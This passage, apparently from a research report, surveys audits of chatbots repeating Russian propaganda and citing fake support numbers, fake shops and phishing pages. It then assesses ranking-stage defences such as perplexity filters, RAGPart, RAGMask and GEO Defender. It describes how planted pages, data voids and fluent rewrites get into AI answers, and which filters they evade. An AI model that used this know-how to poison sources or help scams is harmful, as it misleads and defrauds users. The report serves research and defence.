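The think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021 as a fake human rights organisation. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products, and asked five models about them in English, German and French. Of the answers,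 16.6% endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) wrote questions to target data voids, where reliable sources are scarce, and collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral answered yes in one run and found no evidence for it in another. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation.

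The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), comes from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. It collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and counted citations of sources that hostile states own or influence.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
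|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from the network | Repeats a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten narrow, three general | Supports a false claim | 5% |
| | | Links to the network | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Neutral, biased and malicious, in equal numbers | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | Could serve propaganda | 16.6% |
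| GDI | Known data voids | Repeats a claim, even with a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, asked in Russian | Cites a hostile-state source | 34.6% |
| | The same election, asked in English | | 9.8% |
| | The same election, asked in Latvian | | 4.0% |

### Why the rates differ so much

The ISD audit gives the clearest evidence of how much a question's wording matters. For each of five subjects, Maristany de las Casas wrote one neutral question, one biased question that assumed a pro-Russian view, and one malicious question that demanded material to support such a view. For example, a neutral question asked about the main obstacles to peace, while a malicious one, supposedly from a journalist, asked for a list of war crimes by Ukrainians. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18%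 for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. The overall figure of 18% depends on the audit's use of equal numbers of each type.

That decision affected a later estimate. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* multiplied the estimated number of chatbot answers about Ukraine in the EU by ISD's 18% and arrived at 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers a month. Using the rate for neutral questions instead gives about 308,000. The project considers its estimate conservative, partly because it assumed that people who use chatbots for news do so only once a month. But an answer may cite RT critically, so neither number measures how many people received propaganda as fact.

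In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, none of the 96 answers to general questions linked to the network, compared with 34 of the 320 answers to narrow ones (11%). The published figure of 8% combines both groups, so it depends on how many questions of each kind were asked. GDI was the most selective, using only subjects where it already knew that good sources were lacking, so its 70% doesn't estimate how often people receive such claims when they ask about Ukraine.

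The audits also count different things. GDI counted any answer that repeated a claim, even if the model then rebutted it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of combining claims that chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as disinformation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, so nobody can recalculate the 33% under a stricter definition. The NATO centre's 34.6% measures citations in answers that the researchers found generally factual, so its closeness to NewsGuard's 33% is a coincidence.

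The language of a question can matter more than its wording. ISD found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but it didn't test Russian. In Latvia, questions in Russian returned hostile-state sources almost nine times as often as questions in Latvian. Centrum.cz describes a small audit by the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, who asked six chatbots seven questions. China's DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. Alice once wrote a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre and then replaced it with a refusal, which suggests that its developer was controlling the output. An audit that counted only false answers could mistake such control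 for the effect of planted pages.

The results also depend on which model is tested. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links to the Pravda network, Grok produced six, and ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. Demos tested GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI said it had offered only to developers and had since retired. Mistral likewise said that Demos had tested a raw model rather than its finished product.

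None of the published rates is weighted by how often people ask each question, which is the first factor in the formula for expected effect.

### Can citations separate grooming from data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming and data voids as competing explanations for chatbots' links to the network. They reason that successful grooming would produce links in answers to many kinds of question, while a shortage of good sources would produce them mainly in answers to obscure questions. All 34 links were in answers to narrow questions, so the researchers favour data voids.

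The clustering itself is uncertain because the 416 answers come from only 13 questions, and each chatbot nearly always treated a repeated question the same way. Copilot received three of the questions eight times each and linked to the network every time. Five questions produced links, and all five were among the ten narrow ones. Five questions picked at random from the 13 would all be narrow about one time in five. The researchers' statistical test found a significant effect, but it treated the repeated answers as independent.

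A larger sample might confirm the clustering, and it would still not separate the two explanations. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first:

new odds of grooming = old odds × P(clustering if grooming) / P(clustering if no grooming)

A planted page is most likely to be retrieved where it has little competition, so deliberate planting should also produce links that cluster on obscure questions. Such clustering is therefore about equally likely with or without deliberate planting, and finding it barely changes the odds that the planting was deliberate. Choi and colleagues' live test produced a similar pattern with false pages that were all planted deliberately. ChatGPT used these pages far more often for invented people than for rare species, which had other coverage.

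Alyukov and colleagues consider this objection and reply that the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while an operation meant to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This is a reasonable argument that the operators don't target particular questions, but it does less to rule out a plan to publish everything and let some of it land in data voids. Copying another Telegram post takes almost no effort, so the operators have little reason to work out in advance which stories will lack competition.

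VIGINUM had observed the same pattern in ordinary search more than a year earlier. The network's French site didn't appear among the first Google results for general searches such as "France Ukraine", but in October 2023 it was the top result for "leader palestine syndicate". VIGINUM took this as a sign of search engine optimization, and so as evidence of manipulation, although another study took the same pattern as evidence against manipulation. Neither conclusion is secure, because an obscure website would probably rank this way with or without optimization.

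A data void explains why a chatbot retrieves a page, while grooming is a possible reason for publishing it, so both explanations can be true of the same page. When a propagandist invents an event, as with the Danish F-16 instructor, the lie creates its own data void because no honest reporter has written about the event. The Volnoye claim also filled a data void, but it didn't have to be published for that purpose. Russia's defence ministry announced the village's capture and state media reported it, as they would have done before chatbots existed.

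The citation data also can't show whether chatbots picked up false claims from Pravda articles in training, although Alyukov and colleagues define grooming mainly in terms of training. A model trained on those articles could repeat their claims without linking to them. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims but never linked to the network. Its errors might have come from training, other websites or guesswork, and the audit doesn't show which.

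A better test of the network's effect would compare false claims it published with similar claims it did not, matched by the amount of reliable coverage each had. Another would remove the network's pages from a chatbot's search results and see whether the answers changed. If the chatbot took the same claim from the state news agency TASS instead, the network had added little. GDI ran a similar test by blocking 191 sites in Claude's searches. The number of answers that agreed with the claims barely changed, but the sample of 34 was too small to be conclusive.

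### The case against alarm

That inference is weak, but Alyukov and colleagues have a stronger argument for doubting that the network is influential. They argue that a user receives a false claim only after asking a very specific question on a subject that reliable sources have hardly covered, and only if the chatbot's safeguards then fail. Only four of the 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 answers with a Pravda link either called the claim unverified or connected it with disinformation, though ten presented it as one side of "conflicting reports" and only one explicitly warned that the linked site spreads disinformation.

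Later audits also suggest that the network plays a small role. ISD found two Pravda links in 300 answers, and NDR found that chatbots cited the network for two of 30 queries. In the NATO centre's audit, the network accounted for 1% of citations of hostile-state sources. Chatbots regularly cite Russian state sources, but most of those citations are to outlets and institutions that operate openly.

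Exaggerating the threat can also do harm. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Russian campaigns tend to inflate their own influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets, so researchers who publish alarming findings may help the people they mean to expose. The operators of Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, used up researchers' time by flooding them with requests to debunk false stories. Alarm about disinformation can also make people distrust accurate reporting and support repressive laws. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) asks whether talk of AI grooming amounts to a moral panic.

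The right response also depends on which explanation is correct. If the main problem is missing information, news organisations and search companies can help by covering neglected subjects. Such coverage is less effective against someone who can invent stories faster than reporters can check them.

The Latvian results don't fit either explanation well. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, the opposite of what one would expect if data voids were the cause. The covert network hardly appeared, and citations did not rise before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore attribute the exposure mainly to how assistants select sources in Russian. A comparison with Sweden's 2026 election found a similar bias, with hostile-state sources in 20.9% of Russian-language answers. The lack of a rise is good evidence against a campaign timed for the vote, but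 not against propaganda that had been online for years. The researchers also note that Russia has long worked to influence Russian speakers abroad, which has shaped the media that assistants now search in Latvia. A Latvian voter who asks in Russian may therefore get answers that cite state media even if there is no data void and nobody has tried to manipulate AI.

### What the leaked plans reveal about intent

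The public case that the Pravda operators target chatbots is based on how their sites look and work. DFRLab, which considers this aim almost certain, notes that the sites give crawlers a map of their pages. Ordinary publishers do this too, because it helps search engines.

Internal documents provide better evidence about another Russian operation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned for spreading disinformation on the Kremlin's behalf. The files include plans for a network of reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence both people and chatbots. According to a planning document for Germany dated January 2026, the project had already created 200,000 web pages. The document's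 monthly targets were to edit 100 articles aimed at search engines and to "train" six AI platforms with edited articles.

The files are probably genuine. European officials and researchers recognised their style and content from earlier leaks, and Bloomberg used old domain records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. In *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) report that officials in Russia's presidential administration oversaw the firm's work. They also warn that many files name no author, so it isn't always clear whether a plan came from the firm, the administration or someone else. They describe the German project as a "self-filling knowledge base" that relies on AI.

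These plans are direct evidence that people working for the Russian state want to influence AI answers. They don't establish that the Pravda network has the same purpose, because nothing in the two accounts links it to the Social Design Agency. They also don't show that the effort worked, because the targets measure the firm's own activity rather than changes in answers. Bloomberg's account doesn't explain what "train" means. It could mean publishing pages for chatbots to retrieve, getting pages into training data, or just pasting articles into conversations.

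The firm also had reasons to exaggerate. According to an internal assessment, a false story about President Zelensky buying flats in Dubai got 86 million views, ten million of them from 19 of the project's own contractors. Alyukov and colleagues warn about self-reported successes like this one.

Under a proposal for Armenia, the operators would clone Wikipedia, see which pages attracted the most readers, and insert their own claims into those pages. They hoped for 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, created in January 2026, with pages copied from the Russian-language Wikipedia. Their hosting provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after the country's election. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that such copies can last, because they need many editors to stay up to date. But they might not need to last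 if the aim is to influence one election. A cloned encyclopedia would be harder to recognise than a Pravda site, since most of its text would be accurate.

### Other states

There is less evidence about other governments. DFRLab examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, and found that most of its articles were missing from Common Crawl. The sites load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser, and the archive's crawler doesn't run it, so it saved empty pages. An operation designed to get its articles into training data would probably have avoided this mistake.

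Press releases on the same sites don't need JavaScript, and Common Crawl archived them properly. One release from CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, was about a documentary on the Iraq War, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. State publicity can therefore enter a model through a press release, but CGTN may have wanted only ordinary press coverage.

Israel reportedly signed a contract in 2025 with Clock Tower X, a US firm, for work that included publishing websites to influence how ChatGPT frames its answers. If the reports are accurate, the contract is clearer evidence of intent than anything known about the Pravda network's operators, but it isn't evidence of whether any answers changed.

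## Fake support numbers and shops in AI answers

A scammer can profit if only a few people call a fake number, whereas propaganda has to change what many people believe. Scammers can predict almost exactly how customers will ask for contact details, for example "What is the support number for this printer?" The people asking usually have a problem to solve, and they expect to give account or payment details to whoever answers the phone.

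Even a tiny success rate can therefore be profitable. Suppose 100,000 people a month ask AI assistants for an airline's phone number, and one answer in 500 gives a scammer's number. If a quarter of the 200 people who receive that number call it, and a fifth of the callers lose $300 each, the scammer takes $3,000 a month from one airline's customers.

The generation condition is also easier to meet than for most attacks described so far, because the model only has to copy a number from a page. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes a test of 178 phone-number questions on seven AI systems. The marketing agency ran it after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had given a scam number for Chase Bank. The systems gave a number 91% of the time. When they cited a page, it contained the number in 93% of cases, but 59% of the cited pages belonged to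 third parties, such as the contact directory GetHuman.

The 36% in the title is the share of support numbers that Seer counted as wrong because they were missing from the brand's customer service pages. It doesn't measure fraud, since a company may have several genuine numbers, as the hotel group IHG does. Seer also puts the overall match at 64% but gives 68% for the least accurate system, which is impossible if both use the same measure.

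### From a list of links to one number

Gizmodo points out that scammers planted fake support numbers in Google Search for years before they turned to chatbots. *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of people who bait tech-support scammers, cites earlier research on how such scammers abused search results and adverts. *Engine Fault* (Woodard, 2025) describes more than 150 fake support pages that impersonated 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. When the security company ZeroFox searched for a travel brand's contact number, the top results included a PDF with a false number, hosted on a University of Michigan file-sharing drive.

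Someone who opens that PDF from a list of links can see that it is on a university's site and wonder why a travel company would publish there. If an assistant presents only the phone number from the PDF, the reader loses that clue. The scammer doesn't need a convincing website either, since a line in a review may be enough. This is a change of degree, because Google already showed phone numbers in answer boxes before it added AI answers, and many assistants link to their sources. But someone who already has a number has little reason to open the links.

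Protection against incoming scam calls doesn't help when the victim calls the scammer. Dagens PS's *Googles AI-svar serverar bluffnummer* gives the example of Sweden, where phone companies have had to block calls from hijacked numbers since August 2026, but customers' calls to scammers still go through. Swedish police advise people to get numbers from a company's official app or to type its web address themselves.

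### Dark Sourcery

Most of the evidence on these scams comes from companies that sell protection against them. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described what it believed was the first real campaign to get scam numbers into AI answers. The scammers had put fake airline support numbers on compromised government and university sites, on blogs, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. When the researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave a scam number and called it the official line. A question about booking with British Airways returned the same number. Google's AI Overviews gave several false Emirates numbers, with instructions for booking.

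In other tests, the systems gave the right number even though they had also retrieved pages with scam numbers. The planted pages met the retrieval condition but failed the generation condition. Aurascape expects more of the false numbers to appear in answers eventually, but these results suggest that a model can often choose the right number when it has a genuine source for comparison.

In September 2026, another firm, Vigilance Security, reported a larger operation that it named Dark Sourcery. It found false phone numbers, email addresses and login pages in posts, PDFs, reviews and imitation support pages. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that the content used the names of 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Some of the numbers contained unusual characters that filters may miss but a language model can read. Like the Chinese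 ranking vendors, the scammers repeated their material across many sites, so an assistant that checked whether sources agreed might find that they did.

The researchers rang some of the numbers. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, the people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account and could then ask for card details. Globes describes call centres that offer to do what the customer wants but charge far more than the official price. A customer who gets the right ticket at an inflated price may never realise they rang the wrong company, so there would be fewer complaints than victims.

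The evidence on AI answers is weaker. The press accounts name ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews as targets but don't give the share of answers that contained a false number. ilsoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* mentions a false support number for HP printers as an example of the planted content, not of an AI answer. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" because answers vary between queries, although the researchers said they had supplied documented evidence of active scams.

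Both sides could be right, because if one answer in 500 contained the false number, someone who repeated the question 200 times would have a 67% chance of never seeing it. A saved answer proves that the failure happened at least once, but repeated testing is needed to establish how often it happens. Google replied that its programme of rewards for reported security flaws didn't cover misleading AI answers. Google didn't dispute the findings in that reply, and planting such pages would still break its spam policy.

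The evidence for the campaign's scale comes from Vigilance itself, and ilsoftware.it warns that the firm's count of 374 brands is not an independent census. Kurir reports that the researchers found tens of thousands of pages but that nobody knows how many people fell for the scam. Globes refers to several hacker groups, so Dark Sourcery may be the name of a shared method rather than one organisation. The claim that the scammers were writing for AI systems is an inference, since the same pages could catch people who use ordinary search.

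Reports from victims are mostly second-hand or come from earlier cases. ilsoftware.it relays reports that callers had their payment details stolen after AI systems gave them false numbers. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records financial losses and unauthorised charges, but software wrote the summary, and the OECD says the database doesn't represent its official views. *Google’s AI results show fake support numbers, raising scam concerns* (2025) names one person affected, Alex Rivlin, who looked for the cruise line Royal Caribbean's number in AI Overviews. These cases are better evidence of harm than of intent to manipulate AI answers, because the scammers may have published the numbers for ordinary search users.

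Globes reports that archived copies of a planted page can still supply the fake number after a site has deleted the original.

### Shops that chatbots call official

Podqi, a company that protects brands' intellectual property, tested chatbots' shopping advice in September 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five kinds of question about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers, an average of three per question from each chatbot. About 9% of the answers included a site that Podqi classed as risky. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

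"Risky" domains include dead ones as well as suspected fakes. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店* (2026) reports that Podqi flagged 718 of the 4,437 domains it checked, of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead. A scammer could register a dead domain and open a shop there, but until then a customer who follows the link finds nothing to buy. The 9% therefore overstates how often the chatbots showed a working fake shop, though we can't calculate by how much from the domain counts.

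Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the answers showing one of these sites recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* adds that ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its risky answers and Perplexity in only 2%. Some warnings were of little use. In an answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT said that cheap copies were common on online marketplaces, then cited a dead domain as a source.

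Questions about a brand's regional websites were the most likely to return a risky site, at 16%, compared with 6% for questions about where to buy. About 40 of the brands had no local shop, so the right answer was that no such site existed, and the only pages that seemed to match the question were false. A brand could fill this data void by publishing a list of its real sites. Answers about large brands included risky sites about half as often as answers about small ones, which fits the idea that genuine pages crowd out fakes. But the chatbots added a warning to only 4 of the 125 risky answers about large brands.

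Perplexity sent shoppers to a fake shop for the streetwear brand Stüssy, calling it the official site and the best place to start for guaranteed authentic items, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*. CBS News also says more than 18% of answers "drew on" a fake, infringing or invalid website, twice the rate in other reports. The higher figure may include pages the chatbots used but didn't show.

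Podqi probably raised the rates by including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. It also wrote its own questions and used a different AI model to classify the sites in each of its two rounds of testing. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas en hasta 15%* (2026) notes that one of the brands, Madhappy, is a Podqi client. Google welcomed Gemini's result, and OpenAI said it was still improving its protections. Perplexity replied that it was consistently the most accurate AI in research tests but did not explain the Stüssy answer.

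Podqi's results don't show that anyone built these shops for chatbots. Copying a brand's name and design also deceives people who arrive from a search engine or an advert, so counterfeiters have good reason to do it anyway. A dead domain can't be a current attempt to influence anything. To find sites planted for AI systems, researchers could put the same questions to an ordinary search engine. If a fake shop ranked just as well there, they wouldn't need to assume it was planted for AI systems to explain why it appeared in an AI answer.

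In an earlier case, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found copies of the websites of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm in ChatGPT's shopping results. TechSpot reports that the copies accepted orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. OpenAI said it had removed the Russell & Bromley copies from its search index, according to Infobae. The removal confirms that ChatGPT could retrieve the sites, but it is again unclear whom their makers hoped to reach.

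Scammers can also produce more of these shops than before. Spokeo, a data company cited by CBS News, had identified 65 shops imitating 60 brand names by mid-November 2026 and said that AI tools let scammers build convincing copies in hours. A person who follows a link to a fake shop may notice a strange address or an implausible price, but when an AI agent chooses the shop and pays, the customer may not see the site until after the payment.

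### Phishing pages and the case for GEO

In June 2026, Netcraft, a security company that detects and removes scam sites, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 responses. Responses contained about seven links on average, and 0.28% of all 20,706 links were malicious. In one case, the first link in Copilot's answer led to a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo. In another, an assistant recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of the retailer Kohl's.

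These rates are lower than those from the shopping tests, partly because Netcraft counted only live sites under an attacker's control. Infobae describes a July 2026 test by another company, Searchable, that used more than 72,000 questions about British retailers.

| Test | What counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podqi | Fake, counterfeit or dead site | 8% | 4% | 15% | 9% |
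| Searchable | Dead link, copy or different business | 4% | 5% | 10% | About 7% |
| Netcraft | Live malicious link | – | – | Highest | 1.7% |

Perplexity did worst in all three tests, which makes it less likely that one company's choice of questions explains its result.

Netcraft argues that the danger has changed since its previous study, *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, which found that 34% of 131 web addresses suggested for 50 brands did not belong to the brand. Nearly 30% of all the addresses were unregistered, parked or inactive, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses. Netcraft attributes those errors mainly to models inventing addresses, whereas the malicious links of 2026 came from real pages that the systems had retrieved.

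Part of this change comes from how the tests were done. Techlicious points out that the earlier study used GPT-4.1 models without making clear whether they could search the web, and a model that can't search can't retrieve a phishing page. Assistants were already retrieving such pages in 2025, when Netcraft also published an example in which Perplexity's top result for the Wells Fargo login was a phishing page.

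Netcraft also says its data confirm that scammers are using GEO. The data show that phishing pages reached the answers, but a page can do that without being optimised for AI. Netcraft has better support from a Fudan University study, in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam, while techniques designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. This suggests that GEO could help a scammer. But if the starting rate was the 0.22% that got past the filters, doubling it would give only 0.44%, which would barely support Netcraft's claim that systems catch generic spam but not content engineered for AI search.

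Microsoft has reported attackers who do seem to be targeting AI systems. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites*, criminals copied the websites of free PC utilities such as HWMonitor, and chatbots recommended the copies. The downloaded software gave the attackers remote access to people's computers, some of which they used to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft describes this as search poisoning adapted to AI platforms, but TechRadar doesn't explain how the attackers got their sites into the answers.

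## Countermeasures at the ranking stage

Cloned download sites, paid ranking articles and fake support numbers can change an answer only if the system retrieves them. A search system can therefore keep a planted page out of an answer by ranking it below the pages the model reads, without deciding whether the page's claims are true. Search engines had ways to demote such pages long before AI assistants existed.

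### Link-based trust and spam classifiers

PageRank, Google's original ranking method, treats each link to a page as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes. A new page that nobody links to starts near the bottom. Spammers responded with link farms, large groups of poor-quality sites that link to one another. Search engines then added spam classifiers, programs that learn from known spam to recognise its wording and link patterns. These defences work best when spammers use their own websites. They work less well against a comment in a popular Reddit thread or a PDF on a university's server, which benefits from its host's reputation.

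*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI search resists traditional spam. This is the Fudan University study that Netcraft cited. The researchers searched Google for 11,800 keywords and selected 1,000 spam pages from the top 50 results. The pages used five classic tricks, including link farms, keyword stuffing and cloaking (showing a search engine's crawler a different page from the one visitors see). The researchers then put the same keywords to nine AI search systems.

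On average, the systems answered 15.7% of the queries without searching. When they did search, the spam page was missing from the results 98.2% of the time. When it was in the results, the model left it out of its final references 85.2% of the time. The share that got through is therefore

0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 ≈ 0.22%

This is the source of the widely cited figure that AI search blocks 99.78% of traditional spam. The same calculation gives 1.6% for Komo, the weakest of the nine.

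But the test counted a page as blocked whenever it was missing, for any reason. An assistant that reads only a handful of pages will miss most of Google's top 50, including honest pages, and the test had no honest pages for comparison. The systems' rewording of queries also explains much of the effect. When the researchers ran the reworded queries on Google, 98% no longer returned the spam page. ChatGPT let no spam pages through, partly because it didn't search for 75.8% of the queries. It usually skipped the search because it mistook a bare keyword for a statement.

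In a separate check, other illicit pages did get through, making up an average of 4.9% of the pages the systems retrieved and 0.9% of those in their final references. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues also found AI search engines quoting malicious content and citing malicious websites.

Later papers cite Chen and colleagues as evidence that manipulation aimed at the language model still works where traditional spam fails. The evidence that such manipulation works comes from a different experiment than the evidence that spam fails. The researchers put up 450 websites, 50 for each of nine page styles, and told the systems to search only the researchers' own domain. Of the pages Perplexity retrieved, 28% had paragraphs of half the usual length, 20% were stuffed with likely rewordings of the query, and 7% were plain pages. Because the systems could choose only among these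 sites, the experiment shows how the styles compare with each other but not whether any would succeed in an open search, where traditional spam failed. Both successful techniques were also designed to get a page retrieved rather than to influence the model as it writes.

### Filters for unnatural text

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

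If the model typically gives the next token a 1 in 50 chance, the perplexity is 50. The gibberish passages described earlier usually score very high, but a fluent falsehood, often written by another language model, scores low because its words are probable.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) reports an average perplexity of 143 for ordinary documents. Adding tokens optimised against the retriever ANCE raised it to 5,726. Adding a copy of the question lowered it to 119, and having a trained language model rewrite the document for retrieval lowered it to 74. As with the planted Reddit comments, a perplexity filter would reject ordinary documents before it caught documents manipulated in either of these last two ways.

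*GEO-Bench* (2026), a comparison of 15 ways to manipulate rankings, found the same split between text produced by gradient search and fluent edits. The gradient-search text had 1.6 to 9 times the perplexity of the original page, while every fluent edit had lower perplexity than the original. A language model acting as judge caught some of the fluent edits. At a threshold that flagged 6% of unedited pages, it flagged about 75% of edits that added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of those that adopted an authoritative tone.

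Flagging 6% of honest pages is a serious drawback when planted pages are rare. If 10 of 1,000 pages were planted, the judge would flag about 59 honest pages. It would also flag seven or eight of the planted pages if the attackers had added statistics, but only one if they had changed the tone.

### RAGPart and RAGMask

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences for a narrower problem, in which an attacker adds text to a document unrelated to a question to get it retrieved. Both defences check whether a document's score depends on a small part of its text.

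RAGPart works as follows:

1. Cut each document into five fragments and compute a vector for each.
2. Average the vectors of every possible group of three fragments, which gives ten vectors per document.
3. Run ten searches, each using one of the ten vectors for every document.
4. Keep the documents that appear in the most result lists.

Suppose someone adds a fragment about the Kestrel and lead to a page about garden hoses. The added fragment has a similarity of 0.9 to the buyer's question, and the page's other four fragments have 0.2. Every fragment of an honest page about the Kestrel has 0.5. Six of the ten groups of three include the added fragment, and they average 0.43, so the honest page wins all ten searches. If two of the five fragments are added ones, three groups contain both and average 0.67, so the hose page wins those three searches. With three added fragments, it wins seven.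 In practice, each search returns several documents, so a planted one can receive votes without coming first. The researchers acknowledge that majority voting gives no guarantee in that case.

RAGMask starts by retrieving more documents than the system needs. It hides a few tokens of a document at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the question. If hiding the tokens lowers the similarity by more than a set threshold, RAGMask deletes those tokens. It then reranks the shortened documents and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

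The researchers tested both on four retrievers. The table gives the averages for Natural Questions.

| | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that returned a relevant document | 74% | 49% | 61% |
| Attack success, gradient-chosen tokens | 44% | under 1% | 3% |
| Attack success, copy of the question | 71% | 1% | 6% |
| Attack success, rewritten by a language model | 80% | 5% | 7% |

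With RAGPart, retrieval no longer finds a relevant document for a third of the questions where it had found one, although the paper's abstract describes the defences as preserving ordinary retrieval. RAGMask loses fewer, and probably loses those because the words that matter most to an honest document's score are often the ones that answer the question. The paper lists different mask lengths for the two kinds of measurement, so the RAGMask column may combine two settings. Better settings may exist. In a separate test on financial questions, longer masks and a more lenient threshold cut the success of rewritten documents from 95% to 9%, while the share of questions for which retrieval found a relevant document fell only from 74% to 71%.

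RAGPart does most of its computation while building the index, but each search then compares the question with ten vectors per document instead of one. RAGMask needs no new index but requires more computation for each question. With 20 documents of 500 tokens and masks of 10 tokens, the embedding model runs 1,000 times before the language model receives any text. That may still take less computation than running a large language model several times.

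Neither defence works against a false document on the right subject. The researchers give the example of a text that places Mount Everest in Spain, which is as relevant to a question about the mountain's location as a true one. They argue that no retriever can reject it, because retrievers measure similarity of meaning, not truth. The low success rate for copied questions doesn't mean that RAGPart stops PoisonedRAG, because the rest of the document in this test was irrelevant, whereas a PoisonedRAG text discusses the subject of the question throughout.

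### GEO Defender

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) addresses manipulation by pages that contain no gibberish or false statements. The attacker rewrites one of ten candidate pages in the style that language models tend to cite, but keeps its facts. The paper's defence, GEO Defender, tries to keep the rewritten page out of the model's input and to limit its influence if it gets in.

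The first part is a reranker. The researchers start with a small public model, leave it unchanged, and train an add-on that adjusts its scores. Each training example has an original page, a rewritten version of it, and another honest page on the same question. The training looks at how the add-on changes each page's share of the ranking:

adjustment = log(share with the add-on / share without it)

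If a page's share drops from 30% to 10%, its adjustment is about −1.1. Training pushes the rewritten page's adjustment below those of the two honest pages. It also keeps the honest pages' adjustments close together, so that the add-on doesn't change their order.

The second part is a set of written guidelines on which sources to trust and when not to be suspicious. A language model drafts them by comparing answers that relied on the rewritten page with answers that didn't. The system adds the guidelines to the prompt, so the model that writes the answers needs no retraining.

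Li and colleagues built the defence from 36 examples of three rewriting methods and tested it on 616 cases, which included four methods not found in those examples. Across five models, the defence reduced the share of answers that used the rewritten page from 50.3% to 6.2%. The share was 50.0% with a perplexity filter and 47.0% with a fixed warning about manipulated sources. The results for GPT-5.5 show what each part of the defence contributes. The last column compares the use of honest pages with their use when no page had been rewritten.

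| | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Guidelines only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The reranker alone does most of the work. Adding the guidelines halves the remaining attacks, but the model then uses less honest evidence.

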